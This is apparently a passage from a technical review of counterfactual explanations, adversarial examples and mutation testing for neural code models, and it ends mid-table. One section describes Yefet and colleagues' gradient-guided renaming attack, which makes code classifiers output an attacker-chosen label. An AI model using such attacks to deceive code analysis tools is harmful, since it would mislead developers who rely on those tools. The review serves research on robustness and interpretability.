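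An edit that breaks the third condition can lead the developer to the wrong code. For example, the search might replace the function's return value with `await 5`. No programmer would write this, and the model may drop its warning only because its training data contained nothing similar. The developer would then suspect the return statement, which had nothing to do with the slowdown.

### Adversarial examples

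An adversarial example is also a small edit that flips a prediction, but its purpose is to fool the model, so the true answer must stay the same. In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) started from a Java array-sorting method that code2vec correctly names `sort`, with a score of 98.54%. They then tried two separate edits that don't change what the method does. Renaming the variable `array` to `ttypes` changed the prediction to `contains`, with a score of 99.97%, and adding an unused variable called `upperhexdigits` changed it to `escape`, with a score of 100%.

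Their method uses the model's gradients to find these names. It represents a variable's name as a vector with one entry for each name the model knows, set to 1 for the current name and 0 for the others. Keeping the model's parameters fixed, it computes how changing each entry would affect the probability of the wrong label that the attacker wants. It then switches to the name expected to raise that probability most, runs the model again, and repeats the process until the model predicts that label. On code2vec and two graph networks, this produced the attacker's chosen label in up to 89% of cases and some wrong label in up to 94%.

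Adversarial examples can contain unnatural code. In one C# program, Yefet and colleagues renamed a local variable to `scsqbhj`, and a graph network then chose the wrong field in a different method. This is good evidence that the network relies on irrelevant names, but a developer can't act on it.

The boundary between the two kinds of edit is less clear than the definitions suggest. One of the Facebook models predicts whether a code change could spread untrusted data through a program. For the dialog function, Cito and colleagues give a counterfactual that renames the variable `$content` to `$count` throughout. This doesn't change what the program does, so the true answer stays the same. The edit looks natural, but it breaks the second condition. It still shows that the model's prediction depended on the name, but it doesn't show that renaming the variable would make the code safer.

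### When the true answer stays the same

No search can enforce the second condition, because that would require a program that computes the true answers, and such a program would make the model unnecessary. Cito and colleagues rely on the model's accuracy instead. If the model is nearly always right about natural programs, a natural edit that changes the prediction will usually change the true answer too.

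High accuracy on ordinary programs doesn't guarantee that most counterfactuals are genuine, because the search selects for flips. Suppose a model is right about 99% of natural programs, and a search tries 1,000 natural edits to a program the model has judged correctly. If none of the edits changes the true answer, the model will still get about ten of the edited programs wrong, and the search will return those ten as explanations.

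Cito and colleagues also use counterfactuals to detect wrong predictions. Suppose the only counterfactual for the slowdown warning replaces `genUIElementToRender`, a display call, with `getValue`. A developer can see that the display call doesn't affect speed, so the edit can't have changed the true answer, and the developer concludes that the warning was false.

A senseless counterfactual is a good reason to doubt a warning, but it doesn't prove the warning false. The model has given different answers to two programs that should get the same one, so one answer must be wrong, but it could be the one for the edited program. In the `$content` example, the model may have been right to flag the original and wrong to clear the renamed version. Cito and colleagues say that senseless counterfactuals and wrong predictions often occurred together, though they give no figure.

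### Filling in the blanks

To keep edits natural, Cito and colleagues get the replacements from a masked language model, a network trained, like CodeBERT, to fill in hidden tokens. If the search blanks out `genHandle`, the masked model assigns a probability to every token that could go there. It can use the code after the gap as well as the code before it, unlike a model that reads only from left to right. The masked model only proposes replacements, and the search then runs the model being explained on each edited program.

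The search goes as follows:

1. Blank out one token, get likely replacements from the masked model, and run the model under study on each resulting program. Do this for every token.
2. Save each replacement that flips the prediction as an explanation.
3. From the tokens that didn't produce a flip, choose the most promising one and combine it with each of the other tokens in turn. Blank out both tokens, fill both gaps and test again.
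4. Keep adding one token at a time to the most promising set until the number of rounds reaches a limit.

A set that has already flipped the prediction doesn't grow any further, because shorter explanations are better.

This saves a great deal of computing time. A code change of 219 tokens has about 4 billion possible sets of five tokens, but a search that adds one token per round needs to try only 219 + 218 + 217 + 216 + 215 = 1,085 sets, with several replacements for each. But as with CodeQ's greedy search, a token that doesn't matter stays in the set if the search picks it early.

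Two further rules came from interviews with three Facebook engineers, who each discussed about ten predictions. The first rule is consistency, which means that if the search replaces a name, it must replace it everywhere, because a class with one name in the import statement and another in the code makes no sense. The second is closeness, which means that the tool prefers explanations whose edits are near each other, because the engineers found edits at opposite ends of a code change confusing.

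Cito and colleagues also considered limiting edits to the lines the developer had added, which are the easiest to act on. They decided against it because the models also use the deleted and unchanged lines. A developer who wants only practical suggestions can filter the results afterwards.

### The studies at Facebook

Three engineers and research scientists looked at 30 randomly chosen predictions, each with up to five counterfactuals. They found the explanations useful in 25 cases, and very useful in nine of those. They also judged whether each prediction was a true or a false alarm, and were right in 26 cases. The percentages for each task imply that 20 cases were about slowdowns and 10 about whether a test plan needed a screenshot.

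For correct predictions, the counterfactuals pointed to code that the participants already suspected. One participant warned that this could lead to confirmation bias. The strongest clue to a false alarm was an unreasonable counterfactual, which fits the diagnostic argument above. The explanations that participants disliked often contained senseless edits, such as a call to a method that the class doesn't have. The masked model had produced a plausible name without access to the class definition. In one case, the consistency rule led to too many edits by replacing a name everywhere.

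These results are encouraging, but the study was very small. Even if the 30 judgements were independent, 26 correct answers would be compatible with a true rate from about 70% to 95%. The study also had no comparison group that saw the predictions without explanations, and experienced engineers might have recognised many of the false alarms anyway.

In a second study, Cito and colleagues compared counterfactuals with reasons that experts had written for the untrusted-data model. They drew 30 code changes but kept only 11, because they found no counterfactual with five or fewer replaced tokens for the other 19. Two of the researchers judged whether the explanations matched, requiring at least half of the tokens to overlap. At least one of the top five counterfactuals matched the experts' reason in 10 of the 11 cases. The researchers report this as over 90%, but it is a third of the 30 changes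 they drew.

They used the same 11 changes to compare the counterfactual method with SEDC, a greedy search that removes combinations of tokens until the prediction flips. To win, an explanation had to match the experts' reason, and if both explanations did, the shorter one won. The counterfactual method won or tied in 10 cases, and SEDC won or tied in 2.

This comparison favours the counterfactual method, because the sample contains only changes for which that method had found an explanation. SEDC might have succeeded on some of the other 19. Within the sample, SEDC found no explanation for four changes. For the other seven, the two methods' explanations differed in average length by less than one token. The results suggest that replacement can find explanations where removal fails, but they don't show how often.

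The number of counterfactuals per code change ranged from 1 to 124, and the tool shows only the five that lower the model's score the most. The search takes from 30 seconds for small changes to 10 minutes for very large ones. Facebook could run it in the background and attach the results to the code review, but a developer waiting for them would need a faster search.

### Comparing search strategies

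Lutnik (2024), in *Characterizing Counterfactual Explanation Search Spaces*, looked for ways to speed up the search. This thesis compares four strategies on models that classify C++ functions as vulnerable or safe:

- The exhaustive search tries every edit of up to two units.
- The greedy search mostly continues from the candidate that has lowered the model's confidence the most, but sometimes picks a weaker one.
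- The genetic search keeps a pool of candidates. In each round it discards some of the weaker ones, then fills the gaps by editing or combining the survivors. A candidate's fitness is the drop in the model's confidence, multiplied by a penalty for a change in length.
- The gradient-guided search uses the model's gradients to score each token, deletes the highest-scoring one and repeats this until the prediction flips.

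Except for the gradient-guided search, which only deletes tokens, each strategy could delete a unit, replace it with a random one from the same program, or fill it in with a masked model. The table shows the average number of seconds per counterfactual:

| Search | Overall | Deletion | Random replacement | Masked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 2.55 | 3.07 | 3.13 | 7.02 |
| Greedy | 4.46 | 2.10 | 1.85 | 9.55 |
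| Exhaustive | 6.94 | 73.24 | 34.05 | 819.58 |
| Gradient-guided | 97.21 | n/a | n/a | n/a |

The overall figures are not averages of the other columns. They probably pool all runs, so that runs with many counterfactuals count for more.

The genetic search took more than twice as long with natural replacements from the masked model as with random ones, and the greedy search took about five times as long. For a developer who needs only one counterfactual, the greedy search was the fastest on average, taking 0.61 seconds to find the first one with random replacement.

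The gradient-guided search looks slow because it found nothing in 90% of its runs, and the average includes the time spent on those. When it succeeded, it needed only about two seconds. The failures may be due to how Lutnik set up the search. According to the thesis, it scores tokens by how much they contribute to the opposite prediction, then deletes the token with the highest score. For a function classified as vulnerable, this would remove the best evidence that the function is safe, making a flip less likely. If the search works this way, its failure rate is not good evidence against using gradients.

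The weak detectors missed between 43% and 47% of the vulnerable functions, which left nothing to explain in those cases. For one of the four detectors, no search found any counterfactuals. The exhaustive search found an average of 286 counterfactuals per run, although it changed at most two units at a time. When so many small edits flip a prediction, any one of them is weak evidence of what the model relied on. Lutnik measured how similar the edited programs were to the originals but didn't ask developers whether the edited programs made sense.

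### Removing edges from a code graph

For graph networks, a search can change the connections between statements instead of the text. *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces CFExplainer, a method for explaining vulnerability detectors. It works on a graph whose nodes are statements, where an edge means that one statement passes data to another or controls whether it runs. CFExplainer looks for the smallest set of edges whose removal makes the detector classify the function as safe.

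Testing every set of edges would take too long, so CFExplainer gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the weights together. If A is the table of edges in the original graph (1 for an edge, 0 for none) and m holds one adjustable number per edge, the weakened graph is

Ã = A × σ(m)

where σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and the multiplication is entry by entry. The method then minimises

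L = α · P(vulnerable | Ã) + (1 − α) · distance(Ã, A)

The first term rewards a lower probability of the original prediction. The second is the cross-entropy between the two tables, which penalises changes to the graph. An edge with weight w adds −log w to this second term before averaging, so an untouched edge (weight 1) adds 0, a weight of 0.5 adds 0.69 and a weight of 0.01 adds 4.6. A higher α puts more emphasis on flipping the prediction and less on keeping the graph intact. The best values of α were between 0.5 and 0.9, depending on the detector.

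After 800 rounds of adjustment, CFExplainer removes the edges with the lowest weights, eight by default. It can then test every combination of these eight to find smaller sets that also flip the prediction, which takes at most 255 runs.

Chu and colleagues describe the method as black-box because it never changes the detector's parameters. But adjusting the weights by gradient descent requires the derivative of the detector's output with respect to the edges, which black-box access doesn't provide.

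One example is a flaw in FFmpeg, an open-source video tool. The program reads a number called `chunksize` from a web server's response and uses it to calculate the size of a write operation. A negative number can make the program write past the end of its memory buffer. Removing just the edge that links the statement reading `chunksize` to the one calculating the size flips the prediction, so the developer knows to check the value of `chunksize`.

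That is a helpful hint, but the edited graph doesn't represent a program anyone would write. The size has to depend on `chunksize`, and a real repair would add a check instead of cutting that dependency. CFExplainer is therefore designed to meet only the first of the three conditions, and it doesn't ensure that the new graph is natural or that the flaw is gone.

To evaluate the method, Chu and colleagues used real vulnerabilities and treated the lines that programmers had deleted or modified in the repair as the correct answer. Accuracy is the share of explanations that include such lines, and precision is the share of statements in an explanation that the repair changed. They compared CFExplainer with six methods that look for the parts of the graph supporting the prediction. One of these was an adaptation of the method by Shrikumar and colleagues that sends a signal backwards through the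 network. The strongest baseline overall was GNNExplainer, which searches for the subgraph that is most informative about the prediction:

| Detector | Accuracy, CFExplainer | Accuracy, GNNExplainer | Precision, CFExplainer | Precision, GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 61.23% | 59.06% | 13.84% | 13.68% |
| GGNN | 61.25% | 61.25% | 14.13% | 13.94% |
| GIN | 60.12% | 53.37% | 14.36% | 12.14% |
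| GraphConv | 53.75% | 53.12% | 12.77% | 12.81% |

The paper reports average accuracy gains of 12% to 28%, but those are relative gains over the average of all six baselines, including some weak ones. The method clearly improves on GNNExplainer for only one of the four detectors. With either method, only about one in seven statements in an explanation was part of the repair.

The detectors had F1 scores of only 51 to 56 out of 100. If a detector reaches the right answer for the wrong reason, a faithful explanation should highlight lines other than the repaired ones, and this test would count that explanation as a failure. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on a reliable detector.

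They also measured how often removing the explanation from the graph flipped the prediction. CFExplainer did best for all four detectors, which is unsurprising because it was the only method designed to produce flips. They give these results only as curves.

### Changing a token in the output

A user can also change the output of a code-writing model partway through. *TokenScope* (Esmaeili, 2026) presents a tool that shows the probability of each generated token and the most likely alternatives. When the user replaces a token, the model continues from there. In one example, a small model writes a sorting function in Python, and the user changes `return` to `print` to see what the model writes next. The tool keeps both versions as branches of a tree.

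This shows how much the rest of the program depends on one choice, but not which part of the prompt led to that choice. A good place to start is where the top two tokens have almost the same probability, since the model could easily have picked the second one. TokenScope needs the model's token probabilities and attention weights, and its analysis of code structure covers only Python. Esmaeili describes the tool without testing whether it helps anyone understand a model.

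Because of random sampling, the new branch can also differ from the old one by chance. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, solve this by reusing the randomness of the original run. For each position, their method draws a random number U for every token t in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest value of

log p(t) + U(t)

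If the U values come from the Gumbel distribution, this is equivalent to ordinary random sampling. After the edit, the method computes new probabilities but keeps the old U values.

Suppose that at some later position the model gives `return` a probability of 0.6 and `print` 0.4, with U values of 0.2 and 0.5. The totals are −0.31 and −0.42, so the model writes `return`. If the edit raises the probability of `return` to 0.7, the same U values give totals of −0.16 and −0.70, and the model writes `return` again. With new random numbers, it would have had a 30% chance of writing `print`, and the user might have attributed the change to the edit.

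Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator for every position. Setting only the same random seed would make the model use the random numbers in the wrong places, because it has fewer tokens left to generate after the edit. Their method also works when the user changes the prompt, so it could also reduce the noise in the removal experiments of the previous section. It isn't needed if the user always takes the most probable token. They tested it on two models with 8 billion parameters, using ordinary text instead of code.

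### Counterfactuals written by language models

Asking a language model how the input would have to change for it to give a different answer would be much simpler, but the evidence so far is discouraging, although it doesn't concern code. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) gave seven models simple prediction tasks, such as whether a person of a certain age and education earns more than $50,000. They ran each model on every combination of values, so they knew exactly where its answer changed.

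When the researchers asked for a counterfactual without further instructions, 97% of the answers on the income task flipped the model's own prediction. But the changes were much larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 always flipped its prediction, yet on the heart disease task it overshot the nearest flip by half the width of the data on average. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, only 36% of the answers on the income task still flipped the prediction. Across all models and tasks, the models found the smallest change in 15% of cases.

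*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each doubling in size raised the share of successful flips by about 12 percentage points. Asking the model to identify the reasons for its prediction before making the edit produced smaller edits that agreed better with human reasoning, but fewer of them flipped the prediction. A convincing counterfactual can therefore be wrong about the model, and checking it requires running the model on it in a new conversation.

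Both studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and current models may do better. They can make small edits to code when asked. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) measures how much more code models change than a repair requires. Explicitly asking for minimal edits cut this excess from 0.060 to 0.033 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 0.299 to 0.159 for GPT-5.5, and both models repaired slightly more programs correctly. However, making a small repair that works is a different skill from predicting which small edit would change the model's own answer.

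A language model can also write edits for another model to classify. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes this method for ordinary text, where a large model edits a passage until a smaller classifier's prediction changes. For code, researchers have used counterfactuals written by language models for other purposes. *Success is in the Details* (2025) uses counterfactual programming problems to test whether code models are sensitive to small details, and *VISION* (2025) uses pairs of vulnerable and safe functions to train a detector. *VISION* warns that some of the edits may be unrealistic or noisy, and suggests checking them with formal verification.

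To explain a prediction this way, one could have the language model propose several edited programs, discard those that don't compile, and run the model under study on the rest. If an edit flips the prediction but changes too much, delta debugging can shrink it by undoing parts of the edit and keeping each reversal that leaves the prediction flipped. The result would be 1-minimal, meaning that undoing any one of the remaining changes would restore the original prediction or break the code. A person would still have to judge whether the edit had also changed the correct answer.

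## Applying the same mutation to many programs

A search for counterfactuals accepts any edit that flips one prediction. To find out what a model relies on in general, researchers choose the edit first, apply it to hundreds of programs and count how often the output changes. If swapping the branches of an `if` statement spoils a quarter of a thousand completions, the model depends on the order of the branches. (WheaCha mutates code too, but only to trim a single explanation.)

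### Four possible results

What a result means depends on whether the edit kept the program's meaning, which here is what the program does when it runs:

| | Output stays the same | Output changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Edit keeps the meaning** | The model tolerates this edit. It may follow the program's behaviour, or it may use a clue that the edit left alone. | The output depends on wording or layout. This is a mistake only if the right answer depends on behaviour alone. |
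| **Edit changes the meaning** | The model missed the change, or the change doesn't affect the right answer. | The output depends on the edited code. The model may have followed the new meaning or merely reacted to new text. |

A test needs edits from both rows. A detector that calls every function safe would pass any test with only meaning-preserving edits, and a model that changes its answer whenever the text changes would pass any test with only meaning-changing ones. A model that follows what programs do should keep its output in the first row and change it in the second, at least where the right answer changes.

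The two kinds of edit should also be about the same size. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026), the meaning-changing edits modify 1.0 line per program on average, while the meaning-preserving edits modify 2.4 and sometimes as many as seven. If the meaning-preserving edits disturb a model more than expected, the reason may be that they change more text.

Whether a mutation should change a model's output depends on the task. Renaming every variable consistently can't add or remove a bug, so a bug detector should give the same answer afterwards. The same renaming can change what a good summary says. If a loop multiplies `prices` by `tax_rate`, a good summary mentions tax, but after both names become placeholders, "multiplies each number by a constant" may be the best anyone could write. An edit can also change what a program does without changing the right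 output. For example, changing `<` to `>` can make a sorting method sort in descending order, but `sort` is still a good name for it. Researchers therefore have to decide the right output for each combination of task and edit before they run the model.

A model can take a shortcut and still give a correct, unchanged answer. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) gives the example of a Java program that computes a binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose some items from a larger set. When asked to simulate the program, a language model recognised the method name `binomialCoefficient` and worked out the answer from the textbook formula. This gave the right answer because the code computed the coefficient correctly. A researcher could expose the shortcut by keeping the method's name and changing its code.

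### The main mutations

| Mutation | Before | After | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | `total += price` | `var1 += var2` | kept, if every occurrence changes |
| Reordering operands | `a < b` | `b > a` | kept |
| Rewriting a comparison | `x < 10` | `not (x >= 10)` | kept |
| Adding dead code | `return x` | `if False: x = 0` before `return x` | kept |
| Changing a comparison | `x < 10` | `x <= 10` | usually changed |
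| Swapping variables | `copy(source, target)` | `copy(target, source)` | usually changed |
| Changing a constant | `len(arr) // 2` | `len(arr) // 3` | usually changed |
| Deleting a statement | `j += 1` | nothing | usually changed |

Renaming identifiers is the most common mutation. According to the review *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), 86.5% of studies use it, 64.5% add dead code and 58% change the control flow, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop.

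Different ways of renaming test different things. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) replaces the most frequently used variable with either `VAR_0` or a random string of letters and digits, both of which remove information. *HEJ-Robust* (2026), a benchmark for program repair, uses names that a developer could plausibly have written, so that a drop in performance doesn't merely reflect odd-looking code. A misleading name, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers, supplies false information. A model that made no use of names would perform equally well under all of these changes.

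### Checking the meaning

No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave identically, so researchers combine partial checks. They can restrict the mutation to cases where it should be safe. They can run the original program's tests on the edited one, where a failure proves that the behaviour changed, though the tests can miss some changes. They can also compile both versions with optimisation and compare the machine code. Identical code proves that the programs are equivalent, though equivalent programs can also compile to different code.

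Some edits that look as if they change the meaning turn out not to. This code finds the larger of two numbers:

`biggest = a`
`if b > a: biggest = b`

Replacing `>` with `>=` changes the outcome of the comparison only when `a` and `b` are equal, and then both versions of the program give the same result. Software testers call the edited program an equivalent mutant. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that between 4% and 39% of mutants are equivalent. If 20% of the mutants in an experiment are equivalent, a perfect model would change its output for only 80% of the edits and would seem to have missed the rest.

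Shu and colleagues trained language models to recognise equivalent mutants in Java and C. The models did better than compiler checks and older classifiers, and the best one took 0.04 seconds per Java pair, compared with 2.4 seconds for the best compiler-based method. Such a classifier can flag mutants that may be equivalent, but it can't prove that they are. It is also a problematic check in studies of language models, because it may miss the same changes as the model being studied. *SCRBench* (2026) measures how well language models identify which edit in a sequence changed a program's meaning.

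The opposite mistake appears to be common in published tools. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, found 94 supposedly meaning-preserving edits in 28 publications. They obtained working code for 39 of them, from four publications, and applied each to real C and C++ functions. They checked up to 20 results per edit by hand, and 23 of the 39 edits had changed what at least one function did.

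Swapping the operands of `x != null && x.size() > 0` makes the program crash when `x` is null, because the null check no longer comes first. Even `not (x >= 10)` differs from `x < 10` if `x` is NaN ("not a number"). Whether an edit preserves meaning also depends on what counts as behaviour. Five of the 28 publications treat adding a print statement as meaning-preserving, and *HEJ-Robust* includes added logging and exception handling. These edits preserve behaviour if only the return value counts, but not if output or error handling counts too.

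Hort and colleagues applied the 16 remaining edits to 2,732 functions and ran two vulnerability detectors on the results. The predictions changed in 49% of cases, about equally in both directions, which is almost exactly how often two unrelated coin tosses differ. The detectors weren't just guessing, though, since they had classified about 64% of the original functions correctly. Because the result is so extreme, a useful control would be to have the editing tool read each function and write it out again without any mutation. If predictions change there too, the tool's formatting is partly responsible.

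### Programming concepts

Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, used meaning-preserving edits to test how ten language models with 7 to 340 billion parameters complete Python programs. For each problem, the researchers mutated a correct solution and checked that it still passed the problem's tests. They then cut off the original and mutated programs at the same place, had the model complete each one and ran the tests again.

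There were five mutations:

- Random names replace variable names with strings of five characters.
- Shuffled names exchange the existing names among the variables.
- An if-else flip negates the condition and swaps the two branches. The cut comes right after the condition, so the model has to write the branches in the opposite order. The researchers left out conditions with method calls, since these might change the program's state.
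- A swap of independent statements reverses two blocks that don't affect each other.
- A def-use break applies to a variable that the program assigns twice. It gives the variable a new name from the second assignment onwards.

A(x) is 1 if the completed program passes all tests and 0 if it doesn't. The mutation effect for one program x and its mutated version x′ is

ME = |A(x′) − A(x)|

The average mutation effect is the mean over all programs. A model unaffected by a harmless edit gets 0. The table gives the range across the ten models. The easier problems come from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short exercises, and the contest problems come from CodeContests.

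| Mutation | Pairs of programs | Effect, easier problems | Effect, contest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random names | 1,724 | 12–25% | 13–29% |
| Shuffled names | 1,724 | 15–29% | 16–25% |
| If-else flip | 1,103 | 16–25% | 26–33% |
| Swap of independent statements | 1,624 | 5–13% | 5–13% |
| Def-use break | 299 | 5–22% | 18–34% |

The formula takes the absolute value of each change in accuracy, so an edit counts the same whether it breaks a completion or fixes one, although Hooda and colleagues treat a large effect as a loss of accuracy. Random variation also can't cancel out. Hooda and colleagues report a temperature of 0, which should prevent most variation, but they also say that accuracy is an average over ten completions per problem. If the completions did vary, a model that solved a problem half the time with either version would show an average effect of about 18% from chance alone.

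Swapping independent statements had an effect of 5–13%. This includes any real influence of the swap as well as noise, so the noise is probably no greater than that. For StarCoder, an open model for code, the swap had an effect of 6% on contest problems and the if-else flip had an effect of 31%, a difference that chance alone can't easily explain.

New names affected larger models less. On the easier problems, the effect of random names fell from 25% for the smallest Llama 2 model to 14% for the largest. The effect of the if-else flip on contest problems showed no such trend, at 30% for the smallest Llama 2 model and 29% for the largest. These models date from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

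The researchers also looked for a cause in StarCoder's training data, where `==` is 3.9 times as frequent as `!=`. Replacing `==` with `!=` lowered the share of correct completions by 13 percentage points, while the reverse change lowered it by only 7. Replacing `>` with the rarer `<=` reduced it by 17 points, and the reverse by only 1.5. The researchers relate the model's lower reliability on unusual forms of the same logic to memorisation, but the model could also have learned to use the common operators better from seeing more examples of them.

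A simple difference in accuracy has the opposite weakness to the absolute value, because gains and losses cancel out. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) reports that rewording prompts barely changed overall accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, because about as many problems went from fail to pass as from pass to fail. On HumanEval, where the edits reworded the description and renamed identifiers, they broke 2.5 solutions for each one they fixed. Reporting the number of solutions broken and the number fixed is safest, since either summary can be calculated from them.

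### Removing names and planting false ones

*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) compares a task where names should matter with one where they shouldn't. In the first, four language models summarised Python code with and without its original names. The code consisted of classes from ClassEval, a benchmark of realistic Python classes, and contest solutions from LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o scored each summary against a reference from 0 to 100.

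| Model | Classes, original names | Classes, names removed | Contest code, original names | Contest code, names removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

One class implements the game Minesweeper. With the original names, GPT-4o identified the game and described how a player wins. Without them, it described the code line by line, as updates to a grid. Removing names lowered performance much less on contest solutions, probably because few of their names were informative. The median variable name had about two characters in the contest solutions and eight in the classes.

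Even a good summariser would lose some points when the names are removed, because a description of grid updates is accurate but scores lower against a reference that mentions Minesweeper. But the removed names don't fully explain GPT-4o's drop. The rules of the game were still in the code, and DeepSeek V3 lost 11 points on average, while GPT-4o lost 29.

In the second task, the models had to predict the result of running a program, which doesn't depend on the names at all. Le and colleagues chose programs with complicated control flow, 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench, and ran each model five times. They tried four renaming schemes: placeholders such as `var1`, strings of characters that look alike, terms from an unrelated field such as medicine, and misleading names. These are the percentages of correct answers on the contest programs:

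| Model | Original | Placeholders | Look-alike strings | Unrelated terms | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

All sixteen changes are drops, but only six reach ten points, whereas the paper's text says that nearly all models suffered double-digit drops.

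Look-alike strings hurt performance most for every model, while misleading names barely affected GPT-4o. This is surprising because misleading names should do the most damage if the models rely mainly on what names mean. Look-alike strings make variables hard to tell apart, so part of their effect may come from the models confusing variables rather than from the loss of meaning. The placeholder column is therefore a fairer measure of how much the models depend on meaningful names.

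A further test suggests that models had memorised some answers. Le and colleagues gave the programs new inputs that changed the correct output, then counted how often a model still gave the output from the original dataset. With the original names, GPT-4o did this 13 times on the contest programs and Llama 4 Maverick 9 times. The counts fell to 5 each with look-alike strings, and to 2 for GPT-4o and 3 for Llama 4 Maverick with misleading names. DeepSeek V3 never did this on the contest programs. The counts are small, but it is hard to explain the return of the original output as a calculation error.

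### Changing what the code does

If a model relies on names and familiar patterns instead of the code, it should miss changes that leave those names and patterns in place. Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, tested this with edits that changed a program's meaning. They asked a model to explain a program in plain English, changed the program and asked again in a new session. The model succeeded if a person comparing the two explanations could tell what had changed.

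A change of wording alone therefore doesn't count as success. In one example, a function called `get_min` returns the first element of a heap, which is the smallest, and the mutated version returns the last. GPT-4 described both versions as returning the smallest element.

The first experiment used 12 programs that GPT-4 had written with some manual editing. The researchers made 27 mutants of each program by editing statements, constants and decisions at the beginning, middle and end of the code. Two of the researchers independently judged all 324 results and agreed on 96.6%. GPT-4 succeeded on 76.5% of the mutants of single functions, 33.3% of those of single classes, 28.4% of those of programs with several classes and 17.3% of those of programs that also ran several threads. The kind of edit and its position made no significant difference.

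The decline with complexity may come from GPT-4 leaving out more details of larger programs rather than misreading them more often. Khatib and colleagues describe both kinds of failure. A summary can describe the old behaviour, which is an error, or it can leave out the relevant detail, in which case both summaries may be correct. Omissions are more likely with longer programs, because a summary of a 116-line program can't mention every return value. They don't report how many failures were of each kind, so the error rate is lower than the failure rate by an unknown amount.

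In its clear errors, though, GPT-4 described the behavior that the rest of the text suggested. After the researchers deleted `j += 1` from a merge sort, GPT-4 still wrote that the index increases. In another program, a changed function listed the contents of customers' carts instead of their wallet balances, but still printed the label "Wallet: " in front. GPT-4 wrote that the function printed wallet balances.

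The second experiment used 50 programs written by people for a benchmark called LBPP, with three mutants each. This time, the researchers compared GPT-4 with GPT-5.2:

| Kind of edit | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | 46.0% | 76.0% |
| Decision | 44.0% | 88.0% |
| Constant | 58.0% | 92.0% |
| All | 49.3% | 85.3% |

Only one researcher judged these results, but a gap of 36 points on the same 150 mutants is too large for a few doubtful judgements to explain. In more than 48% of the cases where GPT-5.2 caught the change, it called the altered code a bug. Khatib and colleagues suggest that it may notice departures from familiar algorithms instead of working out what the new code does.

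In their merge sort mutant, `len(arr) // 3` replaces `len(arr) // 2`. GPT-4 wrote that the list should be split in half, which counts as success. But in a standard merge sort, this edit would crash the program, because a list of two elements would split into an empty list and the same two elements, and the function would keep calling itself. So a summary can pass the test by identifying an edit without describing its consequences. LBPP also consists mostly of single functions, and nobody ran GPT-5.2 on the larger programs on which GPT-4 had done worst.

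### When the programs differ in other ways

All these experiments compare a program with an edited copy of itself. When a researcher has only existing programs, some with a feature and some without, comparing the two groups can be badly misleading.

Suppose that a model's average score is 0.8 on short programs and 0.4 on long ones, whether or not they have the feature. The feature makes no difference, but it is more common in long programs:

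| | Long (score 0.4) | Short (score 0.8) | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the feature | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48 |
| Without the feature | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.72 |

The feature seems to lower the score by 0.24. In the language of causal inference, the feature is the treatment, the score is the outcome and length is a confounder, which is something that influences both. The remedy is to compare long programs with long ones and short with short, then weight the results by how common each length is overall. For a treatment t and a confounder z, the adjusted average is

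E[Y | do(T = t)] = Σ E[Y | t, z] · p(z)

The raw average uses p(z | t) instead of p(z), so it gives long programs more weight in one group than in the other. The "do" means that we ask what would happen if we set the treatment to t, rather than selecting the programs where it already has that value. If the two groups are the same size, half of all programs are long, and the adjusted average is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 for both. The average treatment effect is the difference between the adjusted averages with and without the treatment, which is 0 here.

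### do-code

*Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models* (Palacio, Velasco and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called do-code that builds on this idea. The researcher draws a diagram of which factors influence which, uses it to derive a formula like the one above, estimates the effect from data and then tries to refute the estimate. The possible confounders include the number of lines, loops, variables and subwords (the pieces a model splits names into).

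They studied ten models: nine recurrent networks and GPT-2-style transformers, which they trained on Java methods, and a version of CodeBERT. The main outcome was cross-entropy, which is high when a model gives the actual tokens of a program a low probability. The table shows results for three of the models, in the order recurrent network, GRU (a more elaborate recurrent network) and GPT-2:

| Treatment | Association before adjustment | Average treatment effect |
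|---|---|---|
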